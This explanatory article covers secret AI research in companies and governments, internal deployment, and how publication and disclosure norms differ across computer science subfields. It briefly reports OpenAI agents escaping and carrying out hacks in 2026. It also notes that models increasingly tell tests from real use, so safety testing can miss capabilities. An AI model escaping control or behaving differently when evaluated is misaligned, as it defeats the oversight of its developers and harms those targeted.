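# Secret AI research in companies and governments, and how publication norms differ across computer science

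## What secret research means and what is claimed about AI

Secret research is research whose results, methods or products an organisation keeps from outsiders. Companies hold work back mainly to protect a commercial lead. Trade secret law protects commercially valuable information as long as its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Governments can go further and classify research, which legally restricts it to people with a clearance and a need to know. Secrecy in artificial intelligence (AI) draws particular attention because companies in the field used to be unusually open. Albergotti (2024) recounts in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* that large technology firms spent about a decade hiring academics by promising they could keep publishing, but reconsidered that openness after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT.

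People usually ask whether some company or government already has AI well beyond anything the public can see. In January 2025 a rumour spread on the social network X that OpenAI had secretly achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that equals people at nearly all mental tasks. Fortune (2025) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, denied it and told fans to lower their expectations. By August 2026 there was a more definite case. OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little human supervision, had escaped and carried out a series of hacks. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) linked the hacks in part to "a secret unreleased model".

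### Three claims

The claim that the best AI is secret can mean that companies hide their best work, that governments hide theirs, or that some parts of computer science hide more than others. Each of these can be true or false regardless of the others, but people often offer evidence for one as if it settled another.

Acharya and Delaney argue in *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that much of the frontier is inside corporate laboratories. The frontier means the most capable systems that exist at a given time, public or not. Companies used each of the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini internally for months before releasing them. Some of that time goes on safety testing, which Acharya and Delaney welcome. But they argue that companies also have a competitive reason to withhold models. A model that speeds up a company's own engineers would also speed up rivals who bought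 it, so the better models get at research, the stronger the reason to keep them in-house. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), also expect the companies that build the most advanced future systems to use them internally first. Their forecast doesn't specify whether the public would be three months or three years behind.

A milder version of the claim is that companies hide how their models work but not what the models can do. Albergotti reported in 2024 that leading firms were asking employees to keep their accomplishments secret and in some cases to stop publishing. In the same article, Daniel Zhang of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence said that big companies still published many AI papers, but that these were less likely to reveal how the most advanced models work. A much more extreme version is speculative. The forum post *Speculating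 on Secret Intelligence Explosions* imagines AI systems that automate AI research and produce extremely powerful successors within months, while the company says nothing, perhaps because it fears nationalisation. The post also considers objections, including that developers might need customers' interactions to train powerful models.

The claim about governments rests largely on precedent. In one forum thread, for example, the user yokonzo cites the military origins of the internet. The claim also draws on public calls for a state programme. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) reports that a congressional body, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI", named after the secret wartime programme that built the first atomic bomb. That recommendation is not evidence that such a programme is already running. The claim could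 mean that the government's own scientists have trained a model better than any company's, or that the government has early or classified use of a company's model, which would be much less surprising.

The least dramatic claim is that publication norms differ between subfields of computer science, such as machine learning, cryptography, computer security and chip design. A publication norm is what a field expects researchers to make public, where and when. Some research may therefore stay secret out of habit, without any institution trying to hide it. A single company can also publish one kind of research and withhold another. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, told Albergotti that it was committed to publishing all of its safety research but held back findings about capabilities for competitive reasons.

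### Four things a laboratory can withhold

AI research can be secret in at least four ways. Outsiders may not know that a capability exists, may not know the method behind it, may not have the artefacts (the trained model's weights, the code, the data), or may not have access to the working system. Research can be secret in some of these ways and not others. For example, suppose that researchers at an invented company, Fernhill, find a way to train a model on its own failed attempts at mathematical proofs, and that the result solves problems that no public model can solve.

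First, Fernhill can keep the capability itself secret. If it announces a test score instead, it gives away something valuable even if it keeps everything else secret, because rivals learn that the problem can be solved and can assign their own people to it. OpenAI did roughly this in 2025. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, records that an unreleased, experimental OpenAI model solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad at the level of a human gold medallist.

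The method is the training recipe. If Fernhill publishes it in enough detail, a competitor with enough computing power can build an equivalent model without access to the original. If Fernhill keeps it as a trade secret, competitors have to rediscover it or hire someone who knows it.

The most important artefacts are the weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them can run the model. A developer that lets anyone download the weights has released an open-weight model, even if it keeps the data and training method secret. If Fernhill did this, it would give away the finished model but keep what it needs to make the next one. It could not undo the release, because other people would have stored copies.

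The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets out seven levels of sharing for AI models, adapted from work by Bommasani. The most closed level includes Google's Flamingo, which outside users cannot interact with at all. At the next three levels, people can use a model only through a particular application (Midjourney v7), query it from their own software (Claude 4), or also adjust it for their own purposes (GPT-5). The remaining levels range from downloadable weights, as for Meta's Llama 4, to weights, data and code with no restrictions on use.

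The four are not fully independent. If each were either public or hidden, and the weights were the only artefact counted, there would be sixteen combinations. Eight of these are ruled out because anyone who can download the weights can use the model, and anyone who can use the model can find out a good deal of what it does. Even without the weights or the recipe, a paying customer of Fernhill could also reproduce some of the model's abilities through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

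Then there is time. Fernhill's first year and a half might go like this:

| When | Who knows of the capability | Who knows the method | Who has the weights | Who can use the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | The research team | The research team | Fernhill | The research team |
| June | All staff | The research team | Fernhill | All staff |
| September | The public, from a test score | The research team | Fernhill | Staff and a few outside testers |
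| December | The public | The research team | Fernhill | Paying customers |
| The next summer | The public | The public, in outline | Anyone | Anyone |

A journalist who had read Fernhill's announcement would say its work was not secret in September, but a rival engineer trying to copy the method would say it was. Many disputes about hidden AI are similar, so it helps to ask what is hidden, from whom and for how long.

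### How developers make a large model

To build a large model, developers and the workers they employ first gather data such as text and images, much of it from the internet. They then clean it, remove duplicates and filter out what they do not want. Outsiders who use the finished model see none of this, so a developer can keep secret where the data came from, what proportion came from each source, and what it discarded.

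Developing a leading AI model also requires computing power. *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the main training run at weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. A company can decline to say how many chips it used and for how long, but the chips themselves are harder to hide than a training method because somebody has to sell them, house them and supply the electricity.

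A model is a network of simple units joined by connections of varying strength, and its weights mostly record those strengths. Training has two broad stages. In pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake. This produces a base model with broad knowledge but little polish. In post-training, the developer refines the base model by training it further on chosen examples or by using reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs the developer wants and penalises the others. In mathematics and programming, the reward can come from an automatic check that the answer is right. Fernhill's discovery concerns post-training, as do many of the small choices that a company can keep secret without anyone noticing that something is missing.

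During development, developers test models with benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks that give a score) and red-teaming, in which people or automated systems attack the model to find failures. They may publish all, some or none of the results, and may never mention the versions they abandoned. Dangerous capabilities may also go undisclosed because developers fail to find them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so testing before deployment could miss such capabilities.

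Before release, the developer combines the model with other software, such as filters, a chat window, web access and tools that let it plan and act. ChatGPT, for example, is the system around the model GPT-5. Both this software and the computing power used for each answer affect what the model can do, since many current models do better when they can work through more intermediate steps. A company may therefore get more out of a released model in-house than its customers can.

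Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model for its own work, whether or not the model is ever released. Outsiders see least of this kind of use. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, observe that American and European rules as they stood in 2025 concentrate on systems for outside users, whose use is already more visible. Documentation can also become less thorough after a model is released publicly. According to Tech Brew's *Report points to gaps in what tech companies share about AI models* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group that favours AI regulation, examined seven models from several companies and found that as companies moved to gradual updates, they tended to explain each one less fully, which the group called "documentation drift".

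### The documents that reach the public

Most of what outsiders know about this research comes from a few kinds of document. A peer-reviewed paper is one that other researchers in the field checked before a journal or conference accepted it. In computer science, conferences often carry more prestige than journals. A preprint is a paper that its authors post publicly before or without peer review, in this field usually on the arXiv website. A technical report is a company's account of its own system, published without outside peer review. A system card is a developer's report on a model's tested abilities, risks and safeguards, usually released with the model.

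These sources differ in who has checked them. In *Moderating principles* (2022), a moderator of arXiv's section on language and computation describes the site's role as distribution, with "essentially no quality control". Moderators check that a submission is a scholarly article and is in the right category. A preprint is therefore evidence that somebody made a claim by a certain date, which helps establish when a result became public, but not that the claim is right. Technical reports and system cards have a different problem, which is that the company choosing what to include usually also has something to sell.

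### What would count as evidence

Showing that a company is hiding capabilities requires knowing when it had a capability and when the public could first see or use something equal to it. The first date might come from the company's own later account, a court filing, a leaked document or an incident that exposes the model. The gap between the dates measures how far "well beyond" is. Statements made at the time are often weak evidence. BGR, reporting Altman's denial in January 2025, remarked that one would hardly expect him to confirm AGI on X before OpenAI was ready to announce it. If he would have denied it either way, the denial is little evidence that the claim was false. Reports at the time that OpenAI staff were telling friends they were "jazzed and spooked" by recent progress are also weak evidence, since staff might well say that about ordinary rapid progress.

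To judge whether a company has become more secretive about its methods, it is useful to compare what it disclosed about its best models in different years, including their data, computing power, training recipe and test results. Counting papers is not enough, because a company can publish hundreds of papers on side topics and nothing on its main product.

Direct evidence of a secret government programme would be a declassified record, a budget line, a contract or testimony from someone who worked on it. Indirect evidence would include large purchases of chips or electricity that no known project explains, or a group of specialists who all stop publishing at once. Past secret programmes show that governments can keep research hidden, which makes a present one more plausible but doesn't show that it exists. Finding no traces counts against a programme only to the extent that outsiders could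 have seen them.

Testing the claim about subfields requires comparing several fields on the same measure, such as the share of papers that come with code or the usual delay between getting a result and publishing it. Published papers are an awkward sample because they leave out withheld work, and a field with few papers may just be small or slow. A fair comparison would also need data from outside the literature, such as the number of researchers in a field or what they report in confidential surveys about results they never published.

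## How conferences, journals and preprints make computer science public

Computer scientists publish mainly through conferences, journals and preprint sites, and the same work often goes through more than one. Suppose Fernhill, the invented company that trains a model on its own failed proofs, lets its researchers write a paper about the method. Where they send the paper determines how soon the public can read it and how closely anyone checks it before then.

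### One paper, three routes

In most sciences, researchers present work at conferences before publishing it in a journal. In computer science, conference organisers put full papers through peer review and publish the accepted ones in the proceedings, often as the final record of the work.

NeurIPS, one of the leading machine-learning conferences, meets every December and reviews papers on a fixed calendar. Its *Evaluations & Datasets 2026 Reviewing Guidelines* (NeurIPS, 2026), which follow the same timeline as the main track, gave reviewers from 29 May to 25 June to read their assigned papers. They set aside a week in July for emergency reviews and gave area chairs, the researchers who oversee the reviewers, until 22 July to write their first assessments. Fernhill's researchers and their reviewers do not learn each other's identities. The researchers can answer the reviews in a written rebuttal,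 and then the chairs accept or reject the paper. The conference opens a little over six months after reviewing starts.

Conference schedules leave no time for a second round of review. Bowyer (2012), a computer vision researcher who had also edited a journal, explains in *Mentoring Advice on "Conferences Versus Journals" for CSE Faculty* that a competitive conference therefore rejects a paper that needs substantial changes reviewers ought to check. The revised version goes to next year's meeting or to a different conference.

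Fernhill could instead send a longer version to a journal at any time of year. The reviewers comment, the researchers revise, and the reviewers read the paper again, sometimes for several rounds. When Bowyer edited *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence*, a leading journal in his field, it accepted only about 1 in 100 submissions without a second round. Journal papers therefore tend to be more complete, but publication can easily take more than a year.

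The third route is arXiv, where a preprint usually appears within days, after moderation but without peer review. Fernhill's researchers could post the paper there on the day they submit it to a conference, which would publicly establish that they had the idea first. Many machine-learning researchers do this, although it weakens blind review because a reviewer can search for the title. Outsiders often read a result months before anyone has formally checked it, so the date in the proceedings doesn't reliably show when the result became public.

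### Journals attached to conferences

Some research communities have tried to combine the speed of a conference with the revisions of a journal. Database researchers who want to present at VLDB, one of their main conferences, have to submit to a journal, *Proceedings of the VLDB Endowment* (PVLDB). Under the arrangement Bowyer describes, authors could submit all year and the journal guaranteed reviews within two months. Papers accepted by a certain date got a slot at the next conference. Computer graphics has a similar system, in which *ACM Transactions on Graphics* publishes the technical papers from the SIGGRAPH conferences in place of ordinary proceedings. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society, has since extended the idea with its *Proceedings of the ACM* (PACM) journals, which publish papers that conference committees select.

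The two best-known machine learning journals that run independently of any conference are the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR) and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR). Both review papers on a rolling schedule, so authors have no annual deadline. Journal publication doesn't provide a conference audience, but NeurIPS now lets some journal authors present their papers. *Announcing the NeurIPS 2026 Journal Track* (NeurIPS, 2026) listed 88 papers for presentation that December, of which 64 came from TMLR, 16 from JMLR and 8 from the *Annals of Statistics*. That is a small addition to a conference whose main track accepted 5,290 papers the year before.

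### Why conferences gained their standing

Universities traditionally judged academics by their journal articles, which suited computer scientists badly, especially those who built things. The US National Science Foundation worried about how universities evaluated these researchers, so it asked the National Research Council to study their careers. The council's report, *Academic Careers for Experimental Computer Scientists and Engineers* (1994), includes a numerical comparison of journals and conferences.

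The Computing Research Association (CRA), which university computing departments largely fund, turned the report's findings into advice for promotion committees. David Patterson, Lawrence Snyder and Jeffrey Ullman wrote its *Evaluating Computer Scientists and Engineers For Promotion and Tenure*, which the board approved in 1999. They began with the computer scientist Fred Brooks's observation that discovering any fact about nature, however small, is a contribution, but anyone can create a new program or chip, so a computer scientist has to show that the new one is better. Experimental researchers do this by building and measuring it, and Patterson and his colleagues thought that letting other people use it conveyed the idea more effectively than a journal article could.

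Patterson and his colleagues gave three reasons why these researchers preferred conferences. A conference paper took about 7 months to reach print, while a journal article took one to two years. Conference papers received four or five reviews instead of two or three, and researchers could present their work to their peers in person. The leading conferences were also generally more selective than the leading journals. They conceded that conference papers were short and that authors had little time to polish them, but concluded that conferences were superior "in those dimensions that count most".

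Bowyer agreed that committees should not count only journal articles, but he thought this went too far the other way. By 2012 journals were putting papers online soon after accepting them, which removed part of the delay. Four or five reviews had never been normal at all the top conferences, and he saw no reason to disregard polish. The 1999 figures are therefore good evidence of why conferences became prestigious, but they do not show that conferences review papers more carefully today.

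The memo did give departments an authority to cite. The University of Alaska Fairbanks quotes it at length in *Justification of CS Unit Criteria*, which defends separate promotion criteria for its computer scientists. Committees need such guidance because their members often come from other fields and cannot judge a paper on compilers by reading it. The conference's name is a convenient substitute. According to Bowyer, it had also become common for candidates to list each conference's acceptance rate in their promotion files to show how hard it was to get in.

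A venue's name can gain or lose value for reasons unrelated to its papers. In March 2026 NeurIPS announced that it could not accept submissions from organisations under certain US sanctions. *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that the China Computer Federation threatened to remove NeurIPS from its list of recommended conferences. The China Association for Science and Technology also said it would not recognise NeurIPS 2026 papers as representative work in its evaluations. NeurIPS apologised and changed the policy's wording, blaming a miscommunication with its lawyers.

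The CRA has since moved away from simple rules about venues. In 2013, after interviewing more than 75 heads of academic and industrial computing units, a CRA committee recommended changes to hiring, promotion and publication culture. The CRA's *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers* (2025) advises departments to state openly the standards of a candidate's subfield. It also counts software, datasets, benchmarks and early dissemination as ways to share important research, so a department that followed it would give researchers some credit for releasing what their papers leave out.

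### What citations say about the two

Several researchers have used citation counts to test the prestige of conferences. In *Relative Status of Journal and Conference Publications in Computer Science*, Freyne, Coyle and colleagues (2010) used Google Scholar citations to give 15 conferences and 15 journals an impact score, based on 8,764 papers on artificial intelligence and machine learning published around 2000 to 2003. The journals' scores correlated closely with their standard impact factors (0.86). The best conference, AAAI, scored 20, while the leading journals scored 30 or more and the mid-ranking ones between 8 and 19. So the best conferences did about as well as a good journal, but not as well as the best ones.

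Freyne and colleagues also tested whether conferences that reject more papers attract more citations. Across 23 conferences the correlation was 0.54, which they considered weak. AAAI and its European counterpart, ECAI, were about equally selective, yet ECAI's citation score was only 7. These results weaken the case for treating a low acceptance rate as proof of quality, as some promotion committees do.

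Franceschet (2010), in *The Role of Conference Publications in CS*, found a much larger advantage for journals. He searched Web of Science, a commercial citation database, for papers on ten popular computer science topics. Conference papers made up 78% of the total but received only 33% of the citations. Journal papers averaged 5.41 citations each, and conference papers averaged 0.71. Security was the only topic on which conference papers received more citations in total than journal papers. He concluded that researchers would gain more influence from a few polished journal articles than from many hurried conference papers. But the most eminent computer scientists do not seem to have followed that strategy. In his sample of recent winners of the Turing Award, the field's highest honour, about 65% of publications were conference papers.

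Vrettas and Sanderson (2015), in *Conferences vs. journals in computer science*, suggest that the choice of database explains much of the disagreement between such studies. Web of Science covers journals well, while an earlier comparison of leading venues for database research used Google Scholar and found that conference papers did better. Vrettas and Sanderson wanted a larger sample and a like-for-like comparison, so they started from a list of venues that the Australian government compiled in 2010 to assess its universities' research. Computer science accounted for 76% of the conferences on the list but only 4% of the journals, and no other field relied nearly as heavily on conferences.

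They then matched the computer science venues to Microsoft's citation database, which left 630 conferences and 290 journals. These had published over 195,000 and 108,000 papers respectively between 2007 and 2011. Experts had graded the venues from A* down to C, so Vrettas and Sanderson could compare conferences and journals of similar standing. For papers of five pages or more, the average numbers of citations were:

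| Grade of venue | Journal papers | Conference papers |
|---|---|---|
| A* | 7.0 | 9.5 |
| A | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| B | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| C | 2.6 | 1.8 |

The prestige of conference publication in computer science rests on a small minority of conferences. Only the 45 elite conferences averaged more citations than journals of the same grade, with a lead of 36%. Journals were ahead in the two lowest grades. Vrettas and Sanderson describe the two kinds of venue as about equal overall, at 4.7 citations for conferences and 4.5 for journals. But those figures match a plain average of the four grades, which gives the 45 elite conferences as much weight as the 245 in the lowest grade. When they pooled the longer papers regardless of grade, journal papers averaged 4.2 citations and conference papers 2.6.

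In *Author‐based analysis of conference versus journal publication in computer science*, Kim (2019) counted people instead of citations, following 517,763 researchers who had published in both conferences and journals over 57 years. Most of them published first at a conference, and most published more papers there. Their conference and journal papers tended to have different co-authors and title words. Kim concluded that a conference paper is usually not just an early draft of a journal article. Someone who tracked only journals would therefore miss whole lines of work.

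These studies all rely on citations, which show that another author found a reason to mention a paper, but not that its result is correct or that anyone has reproduced it. Counts also depend on who reads the papers, and Freyne and colleagues suspected that European conferences scored poorly partly because researchers elsewhere overlooked them. The averages hide enormous variation between papers, and Vrettas and Sanderson thought that a paper's own quality mattered more than its venue. Elite conferences may also attract better papers, in which case the venue may not have caused the extra citations. The counts cover papers from before the machine-learning conferences grew to their present size, so they can't show whether a NeurIPS paper from 2025 deserves its reputation. They also leave out important results that companies never published.

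### The case against conference publishing

In May 2009 Moshe Vardi, then editor of the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, started a long argument by asking whether computer science was publishing in the wrong way. In remarks that Bowyer quotes at length, Vardi mainly objected that programme committees, the groups of researchers who choose a conference's papers, work under extreme time pressure and cannot referee carefully. Defenders of the system assumed that papers would be checked carefully later, at a journal, but Vardi said that only a small fraction of conference papers ever reached one. He also doubted that conferences were especially fast, since physicists posted preprints on arXiv and the journal *Science* typically reached a decision in two months.

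In *Time for Computer Science to Grow Up*, published the same year, Lance Fortnow argued that fields had become so specialised that few committee members, if any, could judge the importance of most results. Committees that decide by consensus tend to choose safe, incremental papers over work that opens a new direction. Deadlines also push researchers to submit work when it is due instead of when it is ready, and to divide it into the smallest pieces a committee will accept. Fortnow wanted the major conferences to meet less often, accept every reasonable paper for presentation and publish no proceedings, so that they could go back to bringing people together.

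Bowyer describes a conference submission that three senior researchers praised so highly that it went into the session for best papers. Less famous reviewers who had worked on closely related problems later read a revised version for a journal. They found flaws that the first three had missed, and the paper needed major changes.

One critic replied to Vardi that academics naturally preferred conferences because journals reviewed papers so slowly, and Vardi responded by calling for changes to journal reviewing too. Bowyer advised researchers to publish in both conferences and journals. He cites a study of computer vision which found that about 30% of papers in the top three journals had grown out of conference papers by the same authors, and that these were cited more than the rest. Vrettas and Sanderson proposed that computer scientists stop defending conferences in general and promote only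 the very best as places to publish finished work.

Vardi and Fortnow seem largely right about reviewing, since a committee with one fixed deadline cannot send papers back for revision as a journal can. But if conferences had stopped publishing proceedings, as Fortnow proposed, without faster journals to replace them, researchers would have had to choose between an unreviewed preprint and a long wait. Most of the field has kept its conferences and added preprints, so results now come out quickly but often never get the careful refereeing that Vardi wanted.

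### Reviewing under strain

The pressure that Vardi described has grown with the number of papers. *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* reports that submissions to the NeurIPS main track rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025. The conference accepted 24.52% of the 2025 submissions. It had 20,518 reviewers, and because each paper needs several reviews, each reviewer had to take on several papers. The chairs wrote that they had relied more on self-nominated area chairs, many of them serving for the first time, and that growth on this scale makes reviewing noisier.

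ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, handled nearly as many papers the following year. *A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process* (ICLR, 2026) reports 19,525 submissions and 76,139 reviews by 18,054 people, or a little over four reviews per reviewer. ICLR accepted 5,355 papers and reported an acceptance rate of 27.4%, which counts thousands of withdrawn papers as submissions. It accepted about 39% of the papers that reached a decision. Acceptance rates from different conferences are therefore comparable only if the conferences count submissions the same way.

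Submissions have also grown in computer vision. The CVPR 2026 conference received 16,092 papers, 24% more than the year before, and accepted 4,089, according to the Computer Vision Foundation's *CVPR 2026 Fields 16,000+ Paper Submissions on Technical Advances in AI* (2026). Conferences can struggle even to find people to judge proposals for workshops, the smaller meetings that run alongside them. NeurIPS invited 1,021 reviewers for this task and recruited 353, according to its *Announcing the NeurIPS 2026 Workshops* (2026).

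Some reviewers do the job badly. In 2025 NeurIPS rejected 11 papers because each had a co-author who had been grossly negligent in reviewing other people's work. The chairs also noticed reviewers who raised a paper's score just to end a tiring exchange with its authors, then stayed silent or criticised the paper in private discussion. They had evidence that some reviewers were bidding in bad faith for the papers they wanted to review, so they relied more on software to match papers with reviewers. This made collusion harder but probably produced some worse matches.

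Language models have caused further trouble. ICLR ran two automatic detectors over all its reviews and alerted area chairs when both classed a review as entirely machine-written. It also found many submissions that cited nonexistent papers. Software flagged the suspicious references, at least three people checked each paper, and ICLR rejected every paper confirmed to contain a made-up reference. During the discussion period, someone also exploited a flaw in OpenReview, the website that runs the review process, and released the identities of authors and reviewers for a large share of the submissions. Reports of threats and attempted collusion followed. ICLR restored the scores to their pre-rebuttal values and gave every paper a new area chair.

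The chairs of NeurIPS and ICLR believe their decisions still met the usual standard. They may be right, but they were assessing their own work, and similar acceptance rates from year to year don't show that a second committee would have picked the same papers. Acceptance at either conference is still some evidence of a paper's quality, but it is weaker evidence that anyone checked the experiments closely.

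arXiv has become stricter too. In October 2025 it announced that its computer science section would consider review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had accepted them. Ordinary research papers, including one like Fernhill's, can still appear with moderation alone.

### What an accepted paper can leave out

Reviewers mainly judge whether a paper's idea is new, whether it matters and whether the evidence supports it. They can usually do that without the underlying data, the model weights or the complete code. According to *NeurIPS 2026*, an article on the technology trade site FrenchWeb, NeurIPS authors must document whether their data and code are available. This is much weaker than requiring them to release both, since they can document that they are withholding something.

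The conference format makes omissions easy to overlook. In Vrettas and Sanderson's sample, the most common length for a conference paper was eight pages, so even a generous author had to leave things out. A reviewer with several papers to read in four weeks has little time to rerun an experiment, and would seldom have the computing power to do so for a large model. Patterson, Snyder and Ullman pointed out in 1999 that the artefact contains information "that cannot be captured on paper", and described sharing it as a key tradition of experimental research. But conferences made the paper what counts towards a career, and a researcher can get that credit without sharing anything else.

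So Fernhill could publish its method at a leading conference while revealing little about it. It might explain why failed proofs are useful for training, show an improvement on a small open-weight model and report a strong score for its own large model. It could omit how it chose which failures to keep, how it mixed them with other data and how much computing power it used. The researchers would get a prestigious publication, and competitors would learn that the idea works but still have to work out most of the details themselves.

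## How publication habits differ between subfields

Fernhill's researchers would face different expectations about publishing if they worked on ciphers or share prices instead of language models. Researchers in some subfields of computer science get credit for a result only once all of it is public, while in other subfields the people with the best systems rarely publish anything about them.

Sutton and Gong (2017) measured how the use of arXiv differs between subfields. They searched arXiv for 82,427 papers published since 2007 at 63 of the most selective conferences, covering 25 areas of computer science. The share of papers on arXiv rose from under 1% in 2007 to 23% in 2017. The share was above 60% in theoretical computer science and machine learning, and close to zero in some other areas.

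The percentages in the table below are Sutton and Gong's for 2017, and they include papers that authors posted only after acceptance. The other entries describe usual practice.

| Subfield | Main venues | Role of journals | Preprint habit | Who holds the strongest systems | What they usually withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | STOC, FOCS, SODA | Careful checking of long proofs | Very common (STOC 64%) | Nobody; the results are theorems | Little, once a proof is finished |
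| Cryptography and security | CRYPTO, EUROCRYPT; IEEE S&P, USENIX Security, CCS | Secondary | Cryptographers have their own archive | Everyone, for public ciphers; AI developers and state agencies, for finding flaws | Details of unfixed flaws; classified work |
| Systems and databases | SOSP, OSDI; SIGMOD, VLDB | A journal doubles as VLDB's proceedings | Uncommon (SIGMOD 14%) | Large cloud companies | The newest systems, internal code, records of use |
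| Language | ACL, EMNLP, and general machine-learning conferences | Secondary | Now the norm (ACL 46%) | AI companies | Training data, computing power, training recipe, often weights |
| Vision | CVPR, ICCV, ECCV | Fuller versions of conference papers | Common, after a sharp rise from 2014 | AI companies, for generating images and video | The same as for language |
| Robotics and self-driving | ICRA, IROS, RSS | Substantial | Less common (ICRA 15%) | Universities and companies for robots; companies for cars | Driving records, failures, the full driving software |
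| Recommendation and advertising | KDD, SIGIR, WWW, RecSys | Secondary | Mixed (KDD 25%, SIGIR 21%) | Large online platforms | User data, live experiments, current ranking rules |
| Quantitative trading | No main computer science venue | Finance journals carry the academic work | Academics post working papers; firms seldom do | Probably trading firms and hedge funds | Nearly everything |

Preprinting has spread since 2017. In a small interview study, *Everyone Else Does It* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025), nine of 15 academics in AI and human-computer interaction described it as a norm of their community. A doctoral student who works on language said that his field used to wait for acceptance before posting, but that ACL, its main conference, then dropped a rule that stopped authors from posting or tweeting about a paper for a period before submission.

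Conference rules also affected when authors posted preprints in 2017. ACL made authors declare any preprint and rejected papers without review if they had concealed one. Authors posted 46% of ACL papers on arXiv, but only 9% before they knew the conference's decision. At ICML, a machine-learning conference that allowed preprints, authors posted 65% of papers on arXiv, and 48% before the decision. SIGIR discouraged authors from posting during review, and Sutton and Gong found no accepted SIGIR paper that had appeared early. A subfield can therefore look slow to share its work when its researchers are following blind-review rules.

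Subfields also differ in how much they use journals, which averages for the whole discipline don't show. *Analyzing the State of Computer Science Research with the DBLP Discovery Dataset* (2022) reports that 55% of computer science publications are conference papers and 43% are journal articles. An earlier count, from 2009 data, gave 77% and 23%. Researchers seem to be moving towards journals, although part of the change may be due to the two counts using different databases.

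### Theory and cryptography

A theorem is a claim that a conclusion follows from certain assumptions, and the proof is the only reason to believe it. A researcher who announces a faster algorithm but withholds the proof that it works has published a conjecture, and someone else can get the credit by proving it. Readers can check a published proof without data, large computers or access to a company's servers.

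Theorists therefore gain little by withholding part of a finished result. In 2017 STOC and FOCS, two of their main conferences, encouraged authors to post full versions of their papers. Half of STOC's papers that year were on arXiv before the conference announced its decisions. Journals are still useful because conference reviewers rarely check proofs as thoroughly as journal reviewers do, according to *Journals for Certification, Conferences for Rapid Dissemination* (2011). A long proof may be public for years before anyone checks every step.

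A company can still discover a better algorithm and use it privately, but it can't claim credit for a theorem without publishing a proof. If its AI model finds the proof, the company can publish it and get credit while keeping its training method secret, because mathematicians can check the proof without seeing the model. They have to rely on the company's account of how much human help the model had.

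Academic cryptographers publish their designs because they distrust secret ones. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist and cryptographer, argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captured the system and lacked only the key. One practical reason is that every device that uses a cipher contains the design, so somebody will probably extract it eventually. A key is easy to change, but replacing the design in every device is slow and expensive.

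The other reason is that people usually can't prove outright that a practical cipher is secure. Confidence in a cipher comes mainly from many skilled people having tried and failed to break it, which they can only do if they know how it works. The Mifare Classic, a chip in many public transport cards, used a cipher that its manufacturer kept secret. In 2008 researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands worked out the design, found serious weaknesses and published them after a court refused to block publication.

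An arXiv count can also mislead for cryptography, because cryptographers have their own preprint site, the Cryptology ePrint Archive, which Sutton and Gong did not search. Government agencies are the main exception to the field's openness, since they classify much of their research on ciphers.

### Coordinated disclosure of security flaws

Most security researchers who find a flaw in a popular program follow a compromise called coordinated disclosure. They tell the vendor privately, set a deadline and publish the details when it passes. Publishing immediately would warn users but also show attackers what to do. Staying silent would give the vendor little reason to fix the flaw quickly, and users would remain exposed if somebody else found it.

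Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has strongly influenced those deadlines. From 2021 it gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw. If they met the deadline, it waited another 30 days before publishing so that users could install the fix. In July 2025 Willis (2025) announced that the team would also try naming the vendor and the affected product within about a week of reporting a flaw, without giving technical details. He wanted to alert companies that build products from other companies' components, because a chip supplier may have a fix ready long before phone makers pass it on to their customers.

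Project Zero replaced the 90-plus-30 rule in November 2026. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced that it would publish each flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor had fixed it. The period will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 days in January 2028. She gave three reasons, all to do with language models:

- Attackers now find flaws faster, so a secret flaw is more likely to have a second discoverer.
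- Attackers can also work out a flaw from its fix almost immediately, so the extra 30 days gave users "a false sense of secrecy".
- Project Zero itself was finding several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and it could no longer negotiate over each one.

Vendors told Project Zero that an immediate cut to the deadline would expose users while companies were still improving their processes. They also worried that a tight deadline would make companies fix Project Zero's reports ahead of more serious flaws reported by others, or give up on meeting the deadline. Project Zero responded by phasing in the change. It will still make rare exceptions, as it did for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in the design of computer processors.

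Three days later Anthropic shortened its own disclosure deadlines for flaws that its Claude models find in other people's software. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the period from 90 days to 30 for the more serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting with reports made in January 2027. The company argued that if one model can find a bug, another increasingly can too, so a flaw no longer stays private for months. Neither company gave a figure for how often this happens.

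Anthropic and Silvanovich disagree about whether to delay publishing full technical details once a fix exists. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the company generally waits another 30 days so that users can install the fix. Silvanovich considers that kind of wait pointless because the fix already reveals the flaw. She is probably right about capable attackers, especially for open-source software, where anyone can read the change. The wait might still slow attackers who need written instructions.

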